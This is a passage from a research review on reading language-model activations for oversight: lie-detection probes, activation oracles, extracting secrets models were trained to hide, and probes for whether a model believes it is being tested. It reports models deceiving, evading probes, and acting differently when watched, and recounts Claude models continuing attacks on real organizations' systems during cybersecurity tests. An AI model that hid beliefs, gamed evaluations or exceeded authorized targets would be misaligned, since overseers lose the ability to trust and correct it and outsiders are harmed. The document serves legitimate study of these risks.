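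Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, probes worked better on more capable models, but both kinds of activation probe did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. It did well partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

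Adding examples of lies to the probe's training data should help, because in those examples the model's output differs from the truth. In a game where the model had to hide a secret bit, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe trained on both honest and deceptive examples recovered the bit perfectly. But someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have such examples. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief.

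Operators may do better with an alarm that flags answers to distrust without identifying the right ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how much each new pattern differed from it. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples of Bob.

### Other features that behave like truth

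CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is wrong. Any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest is a counterexample, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version, the two outputs add up to one and one of them is zero. Both terms of the CCS error are then zero, as they would be for a probe that tracked truth perfectly.

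The proof shows only that such a probe exists, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy.

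Real prompts often contain someone's opinion but rarely end in "Banana". In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and became comparably clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

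The unsupervised methods in these experiments seem to find whatever feature is most prominent. Burns and colleagues suggested that truth is often prominent, which would explain why CCS worked on their questions, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it could be. But an operator cannot check this without labels. Similarly, in Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS did reasonably well when it saw only Alice's easy questions, but the share of the gap it recovered dropped from 54 to 15 per cent when Bob's prompts were included. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features with another round of normalization, but using labels wherever people can supply them is more dependable. In the quirky models, labelled probes recovered more of the truth even on questions harder than those they were trained on.

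Farquhar and colleagues also worry that a probe may read the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and labels don't rule this out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight published lie-detection probes on these answers, and many failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character.

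Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of belief are separate inside the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe on ordinary true and false statements and another to pick out falsehoods that people of a past era believed. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so the first was probably not just detecting what the character would endorse. An operator could in principle run both probes. However, the paper warns that its truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

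### Negated and reworded statements

If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's output. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann, who also proposed the four standards for belief, found that an early truth probe failed even on negated versions of the statements it was trained on.

The failure seems to depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without "not". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. One explanation is that these layers already represent the link between Paris and France, but not yet the effect of "not" in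 "Paris is not in France". By the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked on both kinds of statement. This answers the objection fairly well, provided that the operator first checks the chosen layer on negated statements.

Haller and colleagues raise a more serious problem. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so any failure had to come from the activations themselves rather than from a probe that had learned only ordinary English.

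On simple statements in their original wording, probes on one version of Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of at least 0.96. On altered versions of the statements, the probes did worse as the probability the model gave the text fell. Haller and colleagues found this decline in all four model families they tested, and it may have been greater in larger models. It remained even when they used only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

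When the model was asked directly whether each statement was true, its accuracy fell more steeply than the probes' did. The probes may therefore have been detecting a real weakness in the model, since an accurate probe should give an uncertain reading when a garbled sentence leaves the model uncertain. Operators who write their own test statements can avoid much of this problem by using plain wording, and a model rarely assigns low probability to text it generated itself. Operators have less control over the wording when the model is acting on someone else's badly written email.

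Milder changes in wording did less harm in Mallen and colleagues' experiments. For quirky versions of Mistral 7B, they replaced their single form of question with at least ten forms in different styles. The mass-mean probe recovered 74 per cent of the gap with the single form and with the varied forms, but CCS fell from 67 per cent to roughly zero. When every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS rose back to 52 per cent.

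A related complaint is that a truth probe trained on one set of questions often fails on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds that a probe can read a signal in each set, but that the signal's direction differs from set to set. Training on several sets together raised the AUROC on new ones by 0.23 to 0.42 for three models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, but by at most about 0.05 for versions of the much older GPT-2. Training on more sets therefore helps with probes that don't transfer, but it doesn't answer Haller and colleagues, whose probes were already trained on the kind of text they were tested on.

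### Moving a probe to another model

Livingstone's operators could read "stuck on" the same way after a software update, as long as nobody changed the model of the switch. Each release of a language model, however, may change what its activations mean. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe still works after such a change. His probes detect harmful requests rather than truth, but the method is the same. He trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

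The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on the main test set. Even a 35-degree rotation, if it were the only change, would preserve about 82 per cent of the distance between the two groups along the old direction. When a developer updates a model, an operator can therefore probably keep the old probe after a quick check on labelled examples.

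Moving a probe to an unrelated model is much harder. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Lee and Kondor's theorem gives reason to expect this, because two models can carry out the same computation in entirely different coordinates.

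The remedy is to describe each activation vector by its relation to the vectors for a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Since both models can process the same anchors, the description means roughly the same thing in each. Probes trained on these descriptions transferred to other models. One that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of 0.780 on other models, 0.038 below probes trained on the model being tested. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, transferred probes scored 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the model being tested, and on one small Llama model no transferred probe did much better than chance.

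*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) finds a similar divide when it scores parts of a model by how well they track whether an answer is faithful to the supplied text. The scores from one model's probes had a correlation of only 0.10 with those from an unrelated model. Aligning the two models' coordinates raised the correlation, but not to the level found between related models. For now, a truth probe will probably need to be retrained on newly collected labels for each new family of models.

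### What a linear probe can't detect

Even a reliable truth probe may read something that the model doesn't use. Walker, Humayun and colleagues prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that this can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The reason is that a later layer can map two separable groups of inputs to the same point.

They also argue for a converse, that if such a network consistently treats two groups differently, a linear probe on some layer must be able to separate them. If this were true, linear probes could detect every distinction the network uses. However, the proof relies on a single unit responding to only one of the groups, and a network could spread the distinction over several units, none of which separates the groups alone.

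Lee and Kondor point out that any set of linear probes misses changes at right angles to all of them, because each probe responds to a single direction in the activations. Lu and colleagues' robot monitor, for example, applied 224 object-state probes to a layer with 4,096 activations, so the activations could change in at least 3,872 independent directions without altering any of the probes' readings. Some of these directions probably don't matter, but the readings can't be used to tell which ones do.

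Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows with a model trained to evade the probe.

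## Turning a model's activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. If an operator has a truth probe and wants to find out whether the model has guessed the user's gender, they need new labelled examples and another probe. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. But language models are also good at guessing, so a sensible answer may not be based on the activations.

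### Training a model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced the task and a way of training for it:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and pairs of questions and answers about its effects. One question might be "What is the assistant's tone?"
2. The target model processes the instruction and a conversation that follows it, and the researchers record its activations.
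3. A second copy of the model, the decoder, receives these activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by the question.
4. Training adjusts the decoder to make the correct answer more probable. The target model doesn't change.

If the decoder always received the activations for the instruction itself, it could learn just to recover the instruction's words. Some training examples therefore include only the activations for the user's message, or for the message and the reply, so the decoder has to use whatever information the target model carried forward from the instruction.

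Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, in the hope that they would learn to answer questions unlike any in their training. Each oracle learned from about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 64,000 | Answer Pan and colleagues' questions about the target's instructions |
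| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words just before or after a passage from the passage's activations |

The last task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text. The classification task includes Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. An oracle's answers about truth therefore depend partly on the same human labels used to train truth probes, and may be wrong for the same reasons.

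To query an oracle, the operator runs the target model on a prompt, records activations from a middle layer, and writes a question after a row of placeholders, one for each recorded vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at the matching placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. The formula scales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from different layers have a consistent size. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the scaled vector is (0, 5), and adding it to *h* gives (3, 9).

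Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took about ten hours on one graphics processor. After that, asking a new question only requires typing it. The oracle also worked on versions of the model that Karvonen and colleagues had trained further.

### Models with a known secret

Scoring an oracle, like testing a truth probe, requires a model whose hidden information is already known. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

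- Secret word: the model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never outputs it.
- Hidden instruction: the prompt contains an encoded instruction, for example to reply in Polish, which the model decodes and follows but won't reveal.
- User's gender: the model gives advice suited to a man or a woman, but denies knowing which the user is.

They then tried to extract each secret. In every trial, a smaller language model, the auditor, guessed the secret from one prompt, the reply, and the output of one elicitation method. This table gives the auditor's success rates on prompts that directly demanded the secret, which the models had learned to refuse. The Activation Oracle figures come from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested the method on the same kinds of model.

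| Method | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Activation Oracle | 21% | 59% | Above 87% |
| Beginning the model's answer for it | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

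The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which gives a list of words. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, each with a short description. The last two methods don't use activations. An operator can write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation when the user is about to guess the secret.

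Asking the models directly was nearly useless because Cywiński and colleagues had trained them to refuse. But asking in an unusual way worked better than any reading of the activations for the hidden instruction. For the other two secrets, it worked at least as well as all of Cywiński and colleagues' activation methods. The oracle was clearly ahead only on the secret word, where it still failed about four times in five.

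The comparison isn't exact, because the oracle answered one question directly, while clues from the other methods went to a small auditor, which had five guesses at the hidden instruction. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

Despite this, operators may still need activations. The two successful tricks probably worked because the secrecy training applied to the assistant's normal replies, but not to replies that somebody else had started or to the user's messages. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that models with more robust secrecy might resist these tricks.

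Results also depend on when the operator reads the activations. The logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42 to 84 per cent when the prompt asked for a hint about the secret word, but success with the same method was only 4 per cent when the prompt demanded the word itself. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without retrieving the word, so the activations may not contain it. An operator will probably get better results by recording activations while the model is doing something that requires the information than while it is refusing to discuss it.

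### Does the answer come from the activations?

A reader can guess "gold" from a hint about a metal used in wedding rings. If the auditor does better with the logit lens, the extra clues may only have steered it towards a guess that the hint already supported. To test this, Cywiński and colleagues ran the untuned base model, which had never learned the secret, on the same text and gave the auditor clues from that model's activations instead.

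| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42% | 24% | 52% |
| Also the best clues from the secret-keeping model | 85% | 49% | 85% |
| Also the same kind of clues from the base model | 30% | 27% | 50% |

These figures are for ordinary prompts rather than demands. The base model's clues made guesses about the secret word worse but helped slightly with the hidden instruction, because the base model could already partly decode it. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the secret-keeping model had learned.

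Cywiński and colleagues also found a flaw in their first draft. They had trained two of the three kinds of model on little besides the secret, which left an unusually strong trace of it in the activations and made the reading methods look far better than they should have. The published figures come from models that they also trained on ten times as much unrelated conversation. A secret that a model learns gradually over a long training process could still be harder to find.

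*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li et al., 2025) raises a more general objection, known as text inversion. Activations preserve much of the input, so a decoder may reconstruct the text and then answer from it, as any language model could. Such a decoder would do well on many tests but tell the operator nothing they couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

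In their test, PersonaQA, the answers don't appear in any transcript. The researchers train a model on biographies of invented people, then give it a prompt with only a person's name and ask the decoder about, for example, that person's favourite food. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the LatentQA decoders that Li's team tested did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people, each with six attributes and 500 biographies and interviews. Their oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time on three open models, compared with about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles were right 35 per cent of the time. They had never seen activations from a model trained on the biographies, so this is fairly good evidence that they can read something besides the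 prompt. But the open models themselves correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people, so asking a model directly is far more reliable when it has no reason to hide the information.

In another approach, Karvonen and colleagues removed most of the prompt's contribution by running the original model and a further-trained version on the same prompt, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and giving the oracle the difference. With a model trained on risky financial advice, the oracle's answers pointed to finance, even though the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing program that used these answers averaged 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was bad. An existing method for comparing models did equally well. An operator could still use the approach after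 a software update to get some idea of what had changed.

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a 2026 successor, still treats text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. It also identifies problems with the LatentQA conversations and with context prediction as a training task. Its proposed remedies include better conversations, activations from several layers at once, training text written by the target model itself, and a stronger injection. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task, which nobody has found yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise lists generalisation beyond the training data among LatentQA's technical challenges.

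An oracle also doesn't indicate when it is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give wrong answers and usually answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. A probe, by contrast, outputs a number that an operator can calibrate on known cases. To check an oracle's answer, the operator can ask it the same question about activations from a model that can't have the information. If the oracle gives the same answer, its original answer was probably a guess.

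### Asking a model about its own state

An operator could also ask the target model what is in its activations, without using a second model. But the model's description might be fluent and still have nothing to do with its inner state. To test this, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a vector for a concept to the model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials he injected nothing.

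To make such a vector, researchers record the activations just before the model replies to a request like "Tell me about lightning", then subtract the average activations for many other concepts. In one of Lindsey's trials, the concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to capitals. This timing matters because a strong injection can make a model write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

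At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it reported almost no injected thoughts in the control trials. Other models did worse. A report is therefore informative, but a missing report does little to rule out an injection. If half of the trials contain an injection and the model misses 80 per cent of those injections, about 44 per cent of the trials without a report still contain an injection.

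Later experiments have kept this design. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that half the trials are controls. A second language model grades the replies, checking separately whether the first model detected an injection and whether it named the right concept, which is harder to do by luck.

Even a correct report can contain invented detail. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the prompt may have encouraged such embellishments and that they may not reflect anything in the activations. Pressing a model for an answer makes this problem worse. In a later experiment at Anthropic, researchers injected no thought but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant".

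### Information that doesn't reach the verbal part

That experiment comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the final layer, at the same position *t* and at every later position *t′*:

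$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 varied prompts. A single prompt would mix up the words that an activation generally leads to with the use the model happens to be making of it there. The lens then gives every word or word piece in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

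*W_U* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into predictions, and "norm" rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The lens doesn't use a second language model to interpret the activations, so it can't produce a plausible but invented answer as an oracle can, but a person still has to work out what the list means.

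The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate step produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time. The model therefore uses the verbal part to reason as well as to prepare reports.

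It is also small: about 25 word vectors are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the global workspace in a theory of the brain that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed. In that theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and only a few of their results enter a shared space where they become available for speech and deliberate thought.

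To test what the rest of the activations contribute, Gurnee and colleagues trained ordinary probes for the intermediate concepts and split each probe's direction into parts inside and outside the workspace. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they also kept the concept's representation inside the workspace fixed. A probe might therefore detect a concept accurately while relying mostly on activations that have little direct effect on the model's reasoning about it.

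Some behaviour depends on information that never enters the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal width and had it continue them. To break its lines at the right place, the model has to keep track of the number of characters per line. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked the model how wide the lines were, numbers did appear in the lens, and it answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with the corresponding numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65", but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

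An operator who watched only the lens while the model wrote would have wrongly concluded that it had no estimate of the width. Asking the model would have revealed the estimate, but asking also changes what is in the workspace, so a reading from the model's answer doesn't measure its state while it was writing.

An experiment on the language of a passage is more worrying for anyone who wants to correct a model. The passage was in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" during every task. Gurnee and colleagues swapped this for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers on essentially every trial but left the continuations largely unaffected.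 An operator who checked this edit by questioning the model would have found every sign that the correction had worked, even though the model was still writing in Spanish.

The lens may miss some of what the model can put into words. It covers only concepts with a single vocabulary entry, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swaps of small numbers in arithmetic-like questions often failed, either because the model handles such numbers outside the workspace or because the lens has the wrong vectors for them. Which explanation is right matters less for the line-width result, because the same swap changed the spoken answer there.

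Probes and Activation Oracles receive the whole vector, so they could in principle read information that the lens doesn't show. A probe for line width would be easy to train, but someone would have to think of looking for it. With an oracle, the operator might not need to train a probe, but Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on secrets, biographies and the subjects of texts, which models readily put into words. It is still an open question whether an oracle could report a line width while the model was only using it to break lines.

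## Whether a model believes it is being tested

A language model that controls a computer may also act on an estimate of whether its surroundings are real or simulated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests.

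### What the models took their targets to be

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems in this way. The three models came to different conclusions:

| Model | First estimate of the targets | Later estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Part of the exercise | Real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Possibly real, then simulated | Still simulated | Continued |
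| Internal research model (one run) | Simulated | Real | Stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation. It did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and the systems gave the year as 2026. It took both as proof that the environment was staged, but the certificates were genuine and the date was right. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and it interpreted later signs of outside activity as scripted parts of the exercise.

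The four Opus 4.7 runs are harder to describe as a mistake about what was real, because the model eventually recognized in all of them that it had reached a real system. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later writes that whenever a model recognized a system as real and kept going, it assumed this was part of the challenge, but the detailed account gives that reason for only two of the four runs. Believing that a system is real is also separate from believing that one is allowed to attack it, so correcting a mistake about whether the system was real would not have stopped Opus 4.7.

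Anthropic's stated evidence for what Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 believed is the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. For the research model, Anthropic reports its conclusion but not the evidence, which was probably the same kind of transcript. Anthropic does not mention questioning the models afterwards or reading their activations. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but a model can also use an estimate it never writes down, as it did with the line widths in the previous section. Anthropic promised to publish a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run and said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

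### Asking the model and reading what it writes

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it looks like a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) objects that the question itself suggests a test. A correct answer shows that the model can tell whether a transcript is a test when asked, but not that it was considering this beforehand.

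The alternative is to count how often a model mentions being tested without being prompted. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published at release, includes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of an early version of the model with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model made unprompted mentions of being tested in 12.7 per cent of runs without written reasoning, down from 26.5 per cent for the older model, and in 17.1 per cent of runs with it, down from 36.3 per cent. But the newer model was 2 to 3 per cent more accurate when testers asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, so counting mentions alone would have suggested a halving of awareness that the other measure did not show.

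How often a model mentions being tested also depends heavily on the scenario. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in all runs of one set of scenarios about sabotaging research, but in only 10 per cent of runs of another set about financial crime.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty test that pressures a model to assert something it doesn't believe. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read three replies to each prompt and scored each from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). The share of replies with any sign of awareness ranged from 0.17 per cent for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1 per cent for Olmo3-32B. GPT-5.4 had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, so these figures are probably underestimates.

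### Probes for being tested

A probe avoids both the leading question and the reliance on what a model writes. Nguyen and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B from pairs of short exchanges. In one pair, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the model answers "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. They calculated the probe's direction the same way as the mass-mean probe's, and scored a new prompt by averaging over all its tokens.

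They trained a probe on each of six sets of examples at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. For each set, they kept the layer that scored best on a collection of prompts from tests and real use. The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829, but these figures are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the same prompts used to choose the layers. The probe they went on to use scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598, so the probe detected more than these obvious clues.

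Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37 per cent of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81, 94 and 100 per cent in the others. They suggest that current safety tests may already look artificial to models. This is plausible, but the probe also gave high scores to maths questions from real users that resembled benchmark problems. A high score may therefore reflect the test-like format of a prompt, even if the model does not believe it is being tested.

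Heidari and colleagues made their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". When they tested whether it could separate MASK prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of all six models. At other layers it was sometimes below 0.5, and in Nemotron3-49B it was about 0.8 in the first few layers and then near chance. Matching the training pairs is a good precaution, but MASK prompts and ordinary conversations still differ in topic, style and length, and the direction could separate them partly by one of those differences.

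The probe's score also didn't predict which replies would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Heidari and colleagues conclude that what a model represents differs from what it writes. But the correlation can't be high when almost every reply scores 0. If 6.1 per cent of replies show awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above all the others would reach only about 0.41, and at 0.17 per cent the limit is about 0.07. The result is therefore good evidence that the probe can't replace the judge, but weaker evidence that the model's words are unrelated to its internal estimate.

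The July incidents expose another problem with the label "being tested". The models were being tested, but their targets were real. A perfect probe for "being tested" would have given the right answer in every run without revealing the mistake. An operator would have needed a probe for "this system is simulated", and perhaps another for "this system is part of the exercise".

### Suppressing the representation

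Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out evaluation awareness as part of the reason for the model's low rate of deception. More recently, according to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

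For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to settle the question by editing activations. It first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model's activations on honeypots with those of a version from earlier in training. Honeypots are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody would find out. The feature that had grown most was one Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic measured this on the prompts alone, so the feature wasn't just responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

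Anthropic then collected 14 vectors that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In each experiment, Anthropic subtracted a multiple of one vector from the activations at every token and counted how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence against itself.

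| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, before editing | Misaligned actions, before editing | Misaligned actions, after the most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All the vectors made the model mention tests much less often on the honeypots, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1 to 5 per cent, or not at all. Ten random features, subtracted at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. This control matters most here because it shows that disturbing the model isn't enough to make it misbehave.

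The edits therefore give fairly good evidence that something in these directions helps keep Sonnet 4.5 from misbehaving. They don't show that it behaves well mostly because it thinks it is being tested. Even the most effective edit left it misbehaving less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which without any edits misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 after them, so later training probably improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognizing tests.

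Editing a representation can show what effects it can have, but not how much it affects behaviour in an ordinary run. To estimate that, Anthropic ran the earlier version ten times on each honeypot and checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance, so most of the variation between runs had some other cause.

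### Results for later models

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5, the effects were smaller. In automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and reviews the results, suppression modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Random features had a smaller effect in the same direction, so part of the increase came from the disturbance itself. Two sets of scenarios showed no change, and blackmail became slightly more common with some vectors. On tests of flattery and of helping to deceive a user, some edits worsened the model's behaviour and others improved it.

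Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is less salient to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5, though it notes that the vectors and scenarios differed between the two models. The UK institute found that Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at recognizing tests when asked, which suggests a slightly different reading, in which the information was probably present but had less influence on its behavior.

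Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding its knowledge of biology from the testers. Suppressing the test vectors had no significant effect on its scores, which is mildly reassuring.

Two system cards from 2026 report a similar pattern, with modest effects on behaviour so far. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression in that model led to modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. The post adds that the edits reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely to separate tests from real use.

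### Strengthening it

Heidari and colleagues pushed four of their models in both directions with the formula

$$a' = a + \alpha\, m\, \hat v$$

where *a* is the vector of activations, *v̂* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average length of the activation vectors. The direction runs from "evaluation" to "deployment", so a negative *α* strengthens the representation of being tested. They tried values from −1 to 1.

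The judge's average score rose by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and often produced no output. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect because the scores were already close to zero.

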